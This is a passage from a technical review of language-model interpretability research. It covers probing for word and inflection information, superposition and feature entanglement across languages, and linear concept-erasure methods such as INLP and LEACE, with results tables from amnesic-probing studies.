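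The other study, *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026), looks at whole sentences. It uses triplets of an original sentence, a paraphrase, and a distractor that reuses the original's words to mean something different. The original might be *A black dog chases a white cat*, the paraphrase *A pale cat flees from a dark-coloured dog*, and the distractor *A white dog chases a black cat*. At each layer, the researchers turned every sentence into a single vector and counted a success if the original and the paraphrase were closer to each other than either was to the distractor.

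Overlapping words caused errors in the comparison throughout the network, though fewer in the later layers. This was true of the Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 models and of two models trained specifically to place sentences with similar meanings close together. Those two almost always succeeded when the distractor changed only a name, but did much worse when it changed an attribute, such as a colour, or swapped the roles of two things.

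Rizwan and colleagues also trained linear probes to identify the exact input token at each layer. Accuracy was very high in the first layers, lowest around the middle of the network, partly recovered after that, and fell again near the end. Li and Subramani's tables show the same pattern for some models. In Gemma-2-2B, the lexeme probe's score falls from 0.94 at the start to 0.69 halfway through the network, rises to 0.79, and ends at 0.73. In BERT, the score declines steadily. Word identity may become easier to recover in the later layers of text-generating models because they have to output a specific token, but neither study tests this.

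Rizwan and colleagues found that tokens were hardest to recover from sentence vectors taken between 40% and 60% of the way through the network. These vectors also did poorly on several standard tests of meaning, such as classifying texts and finding relevant documents. If the middle layers simply lost information about wording and gained information about meaning, scores on these tests should have risen as tokens became harder to recover.

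The persistence of wording has practical effects. BERTScore, a popular measure that uses a model's vectors to rate summaries, scored a distractor full of overlapping words at least as high as the correct summary in 64% of cases. Rizwan and colleagues also changed facts in a model with an editing method called AlphaEdit, then asked it about unrelated facts. The model's top answer changed for 57% of the questions worded like the edited fact and 49% of those worded differently, so shared wording increased the damage but didn't account for most of it.

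### What "encoded early" can still mean

Surface information becomes readable early and, at least in the models that researchers have tested, remains readable in later layers. Word identity is easiest to read in about the first quarter of the network, once the model has joined the pieces of split words, and then weakens without vanishing. Inflection is readable from the first layers to the last.

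An early edit could still be enough, depending on where later layers get the information. If the plural information in layer 20 is only carried forward from layer 2, removing it in layer 2 might remove it everywhere. But attention can also restore it from other words in the sentence, as *les* could for *chats* in French. Probing can't distinguish between these cases because it examines each layer separately.

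### Readable does not mean used

Probes also don't show whether the model uses the properties they find. A property may be left over from earlier layers, or it may be readable only because it correlates with another property that the model does use. Rogers and colleagues point out that the more complex the probe is, the harder it is to tell whether the information comes from the model or from the probe.

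For syntax, the gap between what probes recover and how models behave can be large. Of the 147 probing studies in the review by Graichen and colleagues, 85% reported recovering syntactic information, with no substantial differences between types of syntax. The models' behaviour did differ by type. In a standard English test of whether a model prefers a correct sentence to an incorrect one, median accuracy was above 85% for all kinds of agreement, such as *the cats sleep*, but below 75% for several phenomena closer to meaning, such as which noun a pronoun can refer to. A possible bias towards publishing positive results wouldn't by itself explain why these differences appear in the behavioural test but not in the probing results.

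Li and Subramani tried to steer inflection as well as read it. For each inflection, they took the average activation and subtracted λ times the average for the other inflections, with λ between 1 and 100. They then added this vector to the activations of 1,000 test words. To turn *jumped* into an *-ing* form, they would add the vector for *-ing*. In most models, 98–100% of the words changed category at every layer. They conclude that inflection occupies a compact part of the activation space that is easy to steer.

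The trouble is that the judge was their own linear probe. If *h* is the original activation and *s* the steering vector, the probe's scores after steering are

$$(h + s)\,W = hW + sW$$

The added term *sW* is the same for every word and grows with the size of *s*. A large enough vector in a direction the probe is sensitive to will change almost any prediction. Since the vector and the probe both come from the differences between the same categories, a high success rate was close to guaranteed. Checking whether the model went on to write a sentence that fits *jumping* would have been far more informative. Li and Subramani acknowledge that they measured only the classifier's response, not the model's output. Their two scores also don't record whether the steered vector still encoded *jump*, so the experiment doesn't show whether steering damaged other information.

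The paper's abstract and detailed results also differ on steering. According to the abstract, steering works less well in models whose middle layers squeeze most of their variation into very few dimensions, as GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 do. In the detailed results, the one clear exception is DeBERTa-v3-Large, where steering suddenly weakens about three quarters of the way up, even though its middle layers don't show this collapse.

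Better tests measure what the model predicts. Graichen and colleagues describe one on Gemma 2B, a small model from Google. Researchers shifted the activations for Spanish sentences toward those for English ones, and this flipped the grammatical number of the verb the model predicted. This is evidence that the model uses those activations to choose the verb. Only 19% of the studies in the review intervene in the model, some by removing a property to see whether predictions get worse.

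A property can still affect sentence comparisons at layers where a probe struggles to recover it. In the models Rizwan and colleagues studied, shared wording misled these comparisons most often in the middle layers, where token identity was hardest to recover. An engineer who looked only at the probe could wrongly conclude that wording no longer matters in those layers.

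## How linguistic features come to be mixed with others

An edit aimed at French can change something else for several reasons. The direction for French may overlap with the direction for another property, because the model stores more features than it has dimensions. French also occurs with other properties in the training text, such as accented letters, so a model can learn to use one as evidence of the other. Later layers may also use a single feature for many purposes. If they use one plural feature for French, English and German, deleting it to change the French will also change the English and German.

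These cases all count as entanglement, but it helps to distinguish their causes, because a method that separates overlapping directions can be useless when the link between features comes from the training text or when there is only one feature.

### Why models give features overlapping directions

The standard account of superposition comes from a set of very small networks. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained them to compress a list of feature values *x* into a shorter list *h* and then restore it:

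$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Column *i* of the matrix *W* is the direction the network gives to feature *i*. The researchers controlled how often each feature was present and how much each one mattered to the training score.

How the network represented five features in two dimensions depended on how rare the features were. When all five were always present, the network represented the two most important ones as perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, with their directions arranged in a pentagon.

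Elhage and colleagues explain this as a balance between two forces. Without the ReLU, the training loss behaves roughly like

$$L \sim \sum_i I_i\,(1 - \lVert W_i\rVert^2)^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} I_j\,(W_j \cdot W_i)^2$$

where $I_i$ is the importance of feature *i*. The first sum falls as the network represents more features. The second is interference, which grows whenever two directions are not perpendicular. In this linear version, it never pays to store more features than there are dimensions.

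The ReLU removes some of this interference. If two features have opposite directions, the presence of the first pushes the restored value of the second below zero. The ReLU sets that value to exactly zero, which is correct if the second feature is absent. A negative bias *b* can also cancel small positive interference by pushing the value below zero before the ReLU is applied. Interference then matters mainly when both features are present.

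Overlap is more useful for rare features. Suppose two features each occur on 1% of tokens, independently of each other, and only one dimension is available. If the network drops one feature, it makes an error on 1% of tokens. If it stores both in opposite directions, they interfere only when they occur together, which happens on 0.01% of tokens. If each feature occurred on half of all tokens, they would interfere on 25%, and the network would gain little or nothing from sharing the dimension.

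### Rare words and common properties

There are very many word features, and each is rarely active. The smallest GPT-2 has 768 numbers in each embedding, so at most 768 of its 50,257 token embeddings could be perpendicular to one another. The model can still keep most overlaps small, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Two token identities are also never active at the same position, and the same is true of two-token phrases.

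Elhage and colleagues report that, in their experience, neurons in the first MLP layer of language models are often extremely polysemantic. They suggest that this layer may have to distinguish between readings of the same token, such as *die* in English, German, Dutch and Afrikaans. A feature like "*die* in Afrikaans" is very rare, so the toy model predicts a great deal of overlap. They give no experimental evidence for the observation or the explanation, but both are consistent with a second-layer neuron that Gurnee and colleagues found, which responds to *prime factors* and to pieces of German words. Theexplanation is also directly relevant to French, since "*chat* in French" is the same sort of feature.

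The argument is weaker for common properties, such as plurals, the Latin script and the main training language. When Elhage and colleagues made one of the five features in the pentagon more frequent, the others moved away from it. If language models behave similarly, an individual word or phrase should share its direction more than "plural" does. It is very uncertain whether they do, because Elhage and colleagues expect superposition itself to carry over to real models but are much less sure about the geometry.

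### The cost of removing one of two overlapping directions

The damage from overlap can be calculated. Let *v* be the direction for French and *u* the direction for some other feature, say cooking as a topic. Both have length 1, and the cosine of the angle between them is ρ. The simplest way to remove French is to project it out, which means subtracting from every activation *h* its component along *v*:

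$$h' = h - (v \cdot h)\,v$$

This turns the cooking direction *u* into *u* − ρ*v*. Its squared length is now

$$\lVert u - \rho v\rVert^2 = 1 - 2\rho^2 + \rho^2 = 1 - \rho^2$$

If a later layer detects cooking by taking the dot product with *u*, it now receives only 1 − ρ² of the original signal, whether ρ is positive or negative.

A different linear map can remove French and leave cooking exactly as it was, but Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, prove that such a map has to stretch something else. Call the map *P*. It must send *v* to zero and *u* to itself. Split *u* into a part along *v* and a part along a perpendicular direction *s* of length 1:

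$$u = \rho v + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\;s$$

Applying *P* to both sides removes the *v* term and leaves

$$u = \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\;Ps \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lVert Ps\rVert = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}$$

So the map lengthens *s* by that factor, and its norm, the most it stretches any vector, is at least as large.

| ρ | Squared length of *u* left by projection | Smallest possible norm of a map that spares *u* |
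|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.64 | 1.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 2.29 |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 7.1 |

At ρ = 0.6, preserving the cooking feature seems to do little damage. At 0.99, the map multiplies anything that lies along *s* by about seven, including noise from earlier layers and parts of other features. At exactly 1 or −1, no linear map can remove the other feature and preserve cooking, because *u* and *v* lie on the same line.

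Accepting an approximate result doesn't avoid the problem. If the map may stretch vectors by at most *K*, moves *u* by at most δ and leaves at most ε of *v*, then Samanta and colleagues show that

$$\delta + |\rho|\,\epsilon \;\geq\; 1 - K\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$$

With ρ = 0.99 and *K* = 2, the right-hand side is 0.72, so a map that removes French completely must move the cooking vector, which has length 1, by at least 0.72.

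### Projection and suppression in a small network

Samanta and colleagues also compared ways of removing a feature in a network small enough to follow every contribution. The network compresses 16 features into four numbers and restores them through a ReLU. Each feature has an independent 10% chance of being present and a strength between 0.2 and 1. They gave two features, A and B, exactly opposite directions (ρ = −1) and held the encoder, the part that compresses the features, fixed. They then tried to remove B while keeping A.

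They scored the detection of B by AUROC, the probability that the output for B is higher on a random input that contains B than on one that doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5. These are the averages over 30 such networks:

| Intervention | Detection of B (AUROC) | Mean squared error on A |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.853 | 0.020 |
| Projecting out B's direction | 0.499 | 0.046 |
| LEACE | 0.502 | 0.044 |
| Dividing B's output by 17 | 0.853 | 0.020 |
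| Training B's output towards zero | 0.504 | 0.020 |

LEACE, a linear erasure method designed to change the activations as little as possible, also more than doubled the error on A, as projection did. The doubling understates the damage. Given how the researchers generated the inputs, a network that always marked A as absent would have an expected error of about 0.041. Both edits produced slightly more error than this, so they had effectively removed A. This result follows from the algebra when the directions are opposite, and the comparison doesn't test the gradual damage at intermediate values of ρ.

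Training B's output towards zero did not affect A at all, but this too follows from the design. The encoder is fixed and each output has its own weights and bias, so changing B's can't affect A's.

B's output is the ReLU of a score plus a bias. Training had made that sum negative on nearly every input, so the ReLU returned zero whether or not B was present. In a larger set of 100 networks with the same geometry, Samanta and colleagues restored only the bias to its value from before suppression, and AUROC rose from 0.505 to 0.815. With a threshold that gave 1.1% false alarms, the restored output caught only 35.5% of the inputs containing B. The method also requires a saved copy of the old bias, which an outsider wouldn't normally have.

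A second attempted repair shows why such a test needs inputs without B. Replacing the ReLU with an absolute value made the output for B larger, which could be mistaken for recovery. But the output for A was even larger, and AUROC fell to 0.159.

B could be recovered because the edit changed only the output and left the representation alone. Overlap between A and B was not the cause, since restoring the bias in networks where they started out perpendicular gave an AUROC of 0.811, almost the same as when they overlapped. Overlap determines how much damage editing the representation instead would do.

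The result also depends on the architecture. With an extra trainable layer before the output, restoring the bias brought AUROC only to 0.538. With GELU, the smooth version of ReLU that GPT-2 uses, suppression shrank the output for B to about a twentieth of its size, but AUROC stayed at 0.851 without repair. In networks that learned their own encoder before suppression, restoring the bias raised AUROC from 0.540 to 0.658, compared with 0.795 originally.

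### When the encoder can change too

When the encoder also trained during suppression, at the same learning rate as the rest of the network, the length of B's direction fell from 0.2 to 0.0023. Restoring the old bias then had no effect (0.501). A linear probe's score on the four hidden numbers fell from 0.867 to 0.511, so B had almost disappeared by the standard of linear erasure.

After suppression, a more flexible probe built from decision trees still detected B, though its AUROC fell from 0.931 to 0.722. Adding a small amount of noise to the hidden numbers lowered the AUROC to 0.502, about chance, so the remaining signal was weak and easily disrupted.

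Samanta and colleagues then looked for the cause of the shrinkage by taking networks with B already suppressed and training only the other 15 outputs, with no penalty on B. The length of B's direction still fell from 0.2 to 0.0025. When they repeated this on inputs that never contained B, the length didn't change. Since B is independent of the other features, its presence in the four shared numbers can only disturb their reconstruction, so training on the other features shrinks B's direction. As it shrank, the average error on those features fell from 0.0228 to 0.0152.

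This may help with removing French by retraining, but only if B carries no information about the other features. Knowing that a text is in French helps a great deal in predicting the next word, so training a model to keep its other abilities could also preserve at least part of the French signal. Samanta and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation changes when features are correlated.

Their proof applies to any linear edit in any network, because it uses only the angle between two directions. The measurements are less general, because they come from a network with 16 independent features, one or two layers, and no attention that could bring information back from other words. The researchers don't claim that unlearning in large language models follows the same dynamics. They also tested a tiny transformer with a vocabulary of 32 tokens, where raising the bias for one suppressed token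 increased its probability from 0.0031 to 0.0035. This experiment adds little, because raising a token's bias always increases its probability under softmax.

Exactly opposite directions are an extreme case, but they can arise without anyone imposing them. Across 1,200 training runs, two features ended up nearly opposite (ρ below −0.9) in 48% of the runs where they never occurred together, and in 5% of those where they could freely do so. Singular and plural may be encoded this way, since a noun is rarely both. If a model does encode them in opposite directions, projecting out "plural" also deletes "singular".

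### Features that occur together in the training text

Directions rarely overlap this much by chance. The residual stream of Llama-3-8B has 4,096 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a cosine of about 1/64, or 0.016. Projecting out one therefore removes roughly 0.02% of the other's squared length. Removing 400 random directions would take away only about 10% of an unrelated feature's squared length. Serious damage from a small edit therefore suggests that the features overlapped much more than random directions would.

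Linguistic features that are correlated in the training text can become mixed. Elhage and colleagues found that their toy networks tended to give correlated features perpendicular directions when there was enough room. With less room, the networks placed the features side by side, and with still less, they merged two features into one.

Later work suggests that real text favours side-by-side placement more than this. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, used the same kind of network but replaced the synthetic features with the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, leaving out common function words. Each input recorded which of those words appeared in a stretch of text. The network restores word *i* as

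$$\hat f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\lVert w_i\rVert^2 f_i + \sum_{j\neq i} (w_i \cdot w_j)\,f_j + b_i\Big)$$

where $f_j$ is 1 if word *j* is present and 0 if not. The sum is the interference from other words. In the earlier account it is noise. But *December* and *Christmas* tend to appear in the same passages, so if their directions are close, the interference from *December* pushes the value for *Christmas* up when it usually should be up. The overlap helps the network restore the text.

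Prieto and colleagues found clusters of related words when they compressed text into 200 numbers. The clusters were weaker with 800 numbers, but adding weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, brought them back. They argue that filtering out interference requires a full-length direction for every word, whereas letting correlated words support each other needs much less total weight. They attribute the difference from the earlier results to the data, because a few broad patterns account for much of the variation in text but not in the synthetic features.

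By the same logic, a model with limited room would probably place "contains *é*" near "is French". This extrapolates from an experiment on whole words in a small network. If it holds, the overlap reflects a fact about text that helps the model, so removing the overlap would make the model perform worse.

In real models, there is evidence that features for word meaning are mixed. In *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025) studied the token embeddings of Google's Gemma 3 models. For each of 28 scales, such as kind–cruel, they built a direction from ten pairs of opposites. They then moved the embeddings of individual words along one scale and asked the model where each word belonged on another. Moving *winter* towards "beautiful" also made the model more likely to associate it with kindness.

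The size of these side effects was proportional to the cosine between the two scales, as expected, because adding α*v* to a vector changes its dot product with *u* by αρ. Kozlowski and colleagues argue that earlier work wrongly treated these effects as random, and that an editor can predict them from the angles between scales.

They also tested whitening, an existing remedy that rescales the embedding space so that its directions no longer vary together. Whitening reduces side effects, but it lowered the agreement between the embeddings and human ratings of the words by about 20%. People associate beauty with kindness, so part of the overlap was knowledge about how people use these words. This report has no comparable measurement for spelling or script, but *é* is evidence of French, and an edit that breaks that link could make the model worse at reading both the character and the language.

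### One feature that serves several languages

Sometimes two features share a single direction. Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, looked for such sharing in Llama-3-8B, which Meta trained mostly on English, and Aya-23-8B, a model designed for 23 languages. They trained sparse autoencoders on layer 16, halfway through each network, and a separate probe for each combination of language and grammatical concept, such as French gender or German gender.

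To find which SAE features each probe relied on, they used a fast approximation of activation patching and kept the 32 most influential features for each probe. They then compared the lists. For some concepts, up to half of the features were the same across languages. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender.

The researchers then switched off every feature in Llama-3-8B that was influential in at least two languages. This reduced the probes' accuracy to 61% on average, which the researchers describe as near chance. Switching off only the most widely shared quarter of those features reduced it to 64%. A small set of very general features therefore carried most of the information that the probes used.

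Different grammatical concepts shared fewer features. On average, two concepts had 13.9% of their multilingual features in common, but singular and masculine shared 40.6%. Many languages express both in a single form, as French does with *il* ("he"). Occurring together so often could lead a model to represent them together, so it is hard to tell shared use from correlation in this case.

Brinkmann and colleagues also changed single features while the model translated between English, French, German and Turkish. Setting a feature to a multiple of its normal maximum often changed the tense, number or gender of the translation, and usually left the other two unchanged. For some concepts, changing one feature wasn't enough, and the strength needed varied by concept and language. Some settings produced nonsense, such as endless repetition.

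A feature can thus be quite specific to the plural without being specific to any language. If someone tried to stop Llama-3-8B from using plurals in French by deleting a feature that affects little besides grammatical number, they could damage its German plurals too.

There are reasons to be cautious about the exact figures. The ablation measured probe accuracy, and the researchers noticed that features with a large effect on a probe didn't always have a similar effect on what the model wrote. They also trained the autoencoders mainly on English text, so the dictionaries may lack separate features for less common languages, which would make sharing look more extensive than it is. Layer 16 is in the middle of the network, so the study provides no direct evidence about the first layers.

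*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) partly fills that gap. It examined all layers of Llama 3.2 1B, a smaller model, in 15 languages. Out of about two million SAE features, it identified 503 that several languages share. Those shared by nine or more languages were concentrated in the early and middle layers. Suppressing the features common to all 15 made the model worse at predicting text in every language, and by similar amounts. Editing one of these features in an early layer would be unlikely to affect only French.

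How much a model shares between languages seems to depend on how similar their grammar is. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) traced how models from five families make a verb agree with its subject in 29 languages. The models often reused some of the same attention heads across languages, and the overlap was much greater between languages that mark agreement on the verb than in comparisons with languages that don't conjugate verbs. Gender follows a similar pattern. Earlier work discussed in *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts* (2026) found that gender information transfers best between languages with similar gender categories, and that language family matters less. An edit to French gender would therefore be more likely to affect Spanish, which also divides nouns into masculine and feminine, than a language with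 no gender.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

If two unrelated features merely overlap, an editor can in principle separate them. A map that removes one and spares the other works well when the angle between their directions is moderate, and more precise directions, perhaps from a sparse autoencoder, may reduce the overlap the editor faces. When the directions are nearly parallel, suppressing the output spares the other feature but leaves the information inside the model.

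Like any steering vector, a direction taken from ordinary French and English samples will include whatever else differs between them, such as accents. When features are mixed because they are correlated, it can help to use samples that separate them, such as *Les chats dorment*, which is French without accents, or an English review of a *café*, which has an accent without being French. But language and accents will still be correlated in ordinary text. If the model keeps a perfect record of accents, a classifier can use that record to guess the language, so anyone removing the language feature has to decide how much of the accent record to remove with it.

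Neither approach helps with a shared feature. When French and German use the same plural direction, ρ is 1, and choosing the French examples more carefully will only recover that same direction. The edit has to depend on the context instead, for instance by acting only when the text is French, or target a later step specific to French.

An editor can't tell from a side effect alone which of these remedies to use. Suppose removing a "French" direction makes a model worse at handling accents. The editor can estimate a new direction from samples in which accents are equally common in both languages. If the damage disappears, the old direction included accents because of the samples used to estimate it. If the damage persists, the model may store French and accents in overlapping directions, or later layers may use the same feature for both. Only a controlled test that varies the overlap in a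 language model could establish that the overlap causes the damage.

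## Removing a property by linear projection

Projecting out a single direction often fails to remove a property, because a model can encode the same property in several ways. After deleting the direction that one probe found for French, researchers can train a new probe on what is left and find French again along a different direction. They have developed methods for finding everything that a linear probe could use to detect a property. These methods all multiply the activations by a matrix, but they differ in how many directions they delete and how much other information they damage.

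### Choosing what to delete

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) repeats linear projection to remove a property. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) describes the procedure. Each round trains a linear probe to predict the property, which gives one weight vector for each class, such as noun or verb. It then projects the activations onto the probe's nullspace, the set of vectors whose dot product with every weight vector is zero. The next round trains a new probe on the projected activations. The process stops when a new probe does barely better than always guessing the most common class.

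Each round can delete as many directions as there are classes. With 41 classes and 20 rounds, the total could reach 820, more than the 768 dimensions of BERT-base.

Mean projection needs only one round and no probe. For two classes, it takes the difference *d* between the average activations and projects it out:

$$h' = h - \frac{d^\top h}{d^\top d}\,d, \qquad d = \bar h_{\text{French}} - \bar h_{\text{English}}$$

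After the projection, French and English text have the same average activation. With more than two classes, the method deletes, for each class, the direction from the average of all the other classes to the average of that class.

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues proved in *LEACE* that giving every class the same average activation is enough to hide a property from linear probes trained in the usual way. A linear probe's score is a weighted sum of the activations, so classes with the same average activation also have the same average score. Researchers normally train probes with a convex loss, such as squared error or the loss in logistic regression. For a convex loss, the average loss over several scores is never lower than the loss at their average. Replacing each score with its class average therefore never raises the loss, and because the class averages are equal, no linear probe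 can do better than one that gives every input the same score. Conversely, if the average activations differ, some linear probe can beat a constant score.

Equal averages amount to zero covariance between the activations and the label. Let $\Sigma_{XZ}$ be the matrix of covariances between the activations *X* and the label *Z*. An edit that multiplies activations by a matrix *P*, and perhaps adds a constant, achieves zero covariance exactly when

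$$P\,\Sigma_{XZ} = 0$$

Many matrices satisfy this, including the matrix of zeros, which would delete everything. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the edit that satisfies it with the smallest mean squared change to the activations:

$$r(x) = x - W^{+}\,\Pi\,W\,(x - \mathbb{E}[X])$$

Here *W* whitens the activations, so that all directions have equal variance and are uncorrelated. Π projects the whitened activations orthogonally onto the span of the columns of $W\Sigma_{XZ}$, which isolates the part that covaries with the label. $W^{+}$ undoes the whitening, and the formula subtracts the result from the original activations.

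With two classes, LEACE deletes the same single direction as mean projection, but it also replaces each coordinate with its best linear estimate from the components that have no covariance with the label. In a two-dimensional example from Belrose and colleagues, this halves the mean squared change.

### When two properties are correlated

An example with made-up numbers shows how these methods affect a second property. Let *z* be 1 for a French text and −1 for an English one. Let *w* be 1 if the text contains accented letters and −1 if it doesn't. Half the texts are French, half have accents, and the correlation between *z* and *w* is 0.8, so the two agree in 90% of texts. The model stores *z* and *w* on perpendicular axes.

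Deleting the language axis leaves *w* unchanged, but a probe can then identify the language from accents with 90% accuracy.

INLP would delete both axes. The linear probe that separates French from English by the widest margin uses only the language axis, so the first round deletes that axis. In the second round, a probe can still predict the language from accents, so INLP deletes the accent axis as well. This removes all information about the language, but also all information about accents.

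For LEACE, the covariance of the activations with *z* is (1, 0.8), and the formula gives

$$r(z, w) = (0,\; w - 0.8z)$$

| Text | Share of texts | *z* | *w* | *w* − 0.8*z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French with accents | 45% | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| French without accents | 5% | 1 | −1 | −1.8 |
| English with accents | 5% | −1 | 1 | 1.8 |
| English without accents | 45% | −1 | −1 | −0.2 |

The last column averages zero for both French and English, so a ridge or logistic regression probe would give it no weight. Mean projection produces the same combination of *w* and *z*, but with smaller numbers spread over both axes.

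The output still has the sign of *w*, so in principle it still contains the information about accents. But in nine texts out of ten, the output's distance from zero has fallen from 1 to 0.2. Suppose the signal reaching the later layers includes random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. Those layers would almost never have misread *w* before the edit, but would misread it in about 14% of texts afterward.

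The output also still encodes the language. Its absolute value is 0.2 when language and accents agree and 1.8 when they don't, so a small nonlinear network can recover *z* exactly. Even a simple classifier that answers "French" whenever the output is positive is right 90% of the time, the same as when only the language axis was removed.

This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the share of correct answers is not a convex loss. Logistic regression wouldn't produce that cut-off, since its loss penalises the few texts at ±1.8 heavily. Belrose and colleagues write in their abstract that LEACE prevents all linear classifiers from detecting a concept, but that claim is too strong if detecting it means classifying texts more accurately than chance. The guarantee also depends on the averages and covariances of the texts used to fit the edit, which may differ in other texts. It applies only to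 the activations that LEACE edits, so later layers may be able to recompute the property.

### Amnesic probing

Elazar and colleagues used INLP to test whether a model uses a property that a probe can read. Their method, amnesic probing, removes the property and measures how much worse the model becomes at predicting words. They tested six grammatical properties: each word's relation to the word it depends on (such as subject), its part of speech at two levels of detail, whether it is part of a name and what kind of name, whether it starts a phrase, and whether it ends one. None of these is purely a surface property, but the method would be the same for script or language.

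They first edited the last layer of BERT-base, with every word visible in the input, so BERT only had to reproduce each word. Without the edit, BERT got about 94% of the words right. Deleting many directions could hurt performance regardless of what they encode, so the researchers also deleted the same number of random directions for comparison. All figures in the last three columns are percentages.

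| Property removed | Directions deleted | Probe accuracy before removal | Words correct after removal | Words correct after random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 585 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 264 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 133 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
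| End of phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probe accuracy was a poor guide to the effect of removal. A probe could find the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, but removing that information didn't hurt word prediction at all, so the last step of the model apparently doesn't need it. The grammatical relation was the hardest property for a probe to find, yet removing it hurt word prediction the most. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of removal was below 0.1 in absolute value, though six properties are too few to rule out a moderate correlation.

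The size of the effect is harder to interpret. The order of the properties by damage matches their order by number of deleted directions, so Elazar and colleagues warn against ranking the properties by importance. For grammatical relations, INLP deleted nearly the whole space, and deleting random directions was almost as harmful.

As a second control, they gave the model the correct labels back as an extra input and retrained its output step. Accuracy recovered fully for the 12 parts of speech but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, so INLP had also removed other information in that case.

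The researchers also hid each word from BERT and made it guess the word from context. Removing information about the 12 parts of speech then reduced accuracy on conjunctions from 78% to 4%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. In some sentences, the edit changed BERT's predictions from *and*, *of* and *a* to *rotate*, *say* and *final*. There are few conjunctions and thousands of nouns, so knowing the part of speech narrows the choice much more when the hidden word is a conjunction.

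### Removing a property at one layer and probing the next

To see whether a removal lasts, Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information at one layer and trained new probes on every later layer. When the word was visible, the later probes were 6 to 13 percentage points below their normal accuracy after an edit to any of the first seven layers, and 17 to 46 points below it after an edit to a higher layer.

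The early removals may have failed to last because BERT's representations still identified the word. A linear edit that removes "noun" doesn't remove the information that the word is *table*, and later layers can infer the part of speech from that. When the word was hidden, the pattern reversed, and removing the part of speech at the second layer left later probes with an accuracy of only 33–42%, compared with 32% for always guessing the most common class.

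A surface property such as language is closer to the first case, because the tokens that reveal it are in the input. However, these experiments used INLP on one small model, and Elazar and colleagues found no consistent pattern across the other properties when they hid words.

### The objection to INLP, and a repeat of the experiment

Elazar and colleagues acknowledged that their probes could rely on any feature that correlates with the label. In 2022, Kumar, Tan and Sharma made a broader case against using probes to remove properties. According to Belrose and colleagues, Kumar and colleagues showed mathematically and experimentally that INLP needlessly damages useful parts of the activations, including parts orthogonal to the property.

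Shauli Ravfogel, who led the development of INLP, also co-wrote the LEACE paper, which accepts this criticism. Instead of relying on probes, LEACE deletes only what covaries with the label. To remove 18 parts of speech, LEACE reduced the number of independent directions in BERT's activations by 17, while 20 rounds of INLP reduced it by 360. This addresses the complaint about needless damage, but LEACE can't prevent damage that comes from the correlation itself, such as the weaker record of accents in the example.

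The choice of method can also change where a property seems to matter. When Belrose and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from one BERT layer at a time, INLP did the most damage at layer 6. LEACE had only a mild effect up to layer 8 and its largest effect at layer 11.

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the main experiment with all three methods, but for only three of the six properties because the data for the others was not available. Each column in this table is a property they removed from the last layer. From the third row on, the numbers are the percentage of visible words that BERT predicted correctly.

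| | Grammatical relation | Part of speech, 45 classes | Part of speech, 12 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions deleted by INLP | 779 | 765 | 240 |
| Directions deleted by mean projection or LEACE | 41 | 45 | 12 |
| No edit | 94.1 | 94.1 | 94.1 |
| INLP | 8.7 | 14.6 | 73.0 |
| Random deletion, as many as INLP | 4.7 | 4.9 | 90.2 |
| Mean projection | 79.5 | 65.4 | 86.9 |
| Random deletion, as many as mean projection | 94.0 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
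| LEACE | 86.8 | 71.0 | 90.2 |
| Random deletion, as many as LEACE | 93.7 | 94.0 | 94.0 |

For the first two properties, random deletion on the scale of INLP almost destroyed word prediction and did more harm than INLP itself. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues conclude that INLP can't show whether BERT uses these properties. Random deletion on the scale of mean projection or LEACE had almost no effect, so the drop in word prediction after using those methods must be related to what the deleted directions encode.

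Part of the contrast arises because the control deleted more than INLP did, even though both used the same number of directions. Random directions are almost never redundant, so 779 of them cover all 768 dimensions and leave nothing. INLP's directions partly repeated one another, and deleting them reduced the number of independent directions in the test data from 739 to about 110. For the 12 parts of speech, INLP deleted only 240 directions, random deletion was fairly harmless, and INLP passed the test.

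The more precise methods also give a much smaller estimate of how much BERT depends on these properties. Removing the 12 parts of speech lowered accuracy by 21 percentage points with INLP, and by 32 in the original study, but by only 4 with LEACE. Much of INLP's effect probably came from damage to other information. But LEACE may also have left more of the property in a usable form, as the cut-off at zero did in the example with accents. After mean projection or LEACE, restoring the correct labels brought accuracy to nearly 97% for all three properties, which suggests that these methods destroyed little else that the output step needed. The published figures are from a single run on one model.

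### Scrubbing parts of speech from every layer

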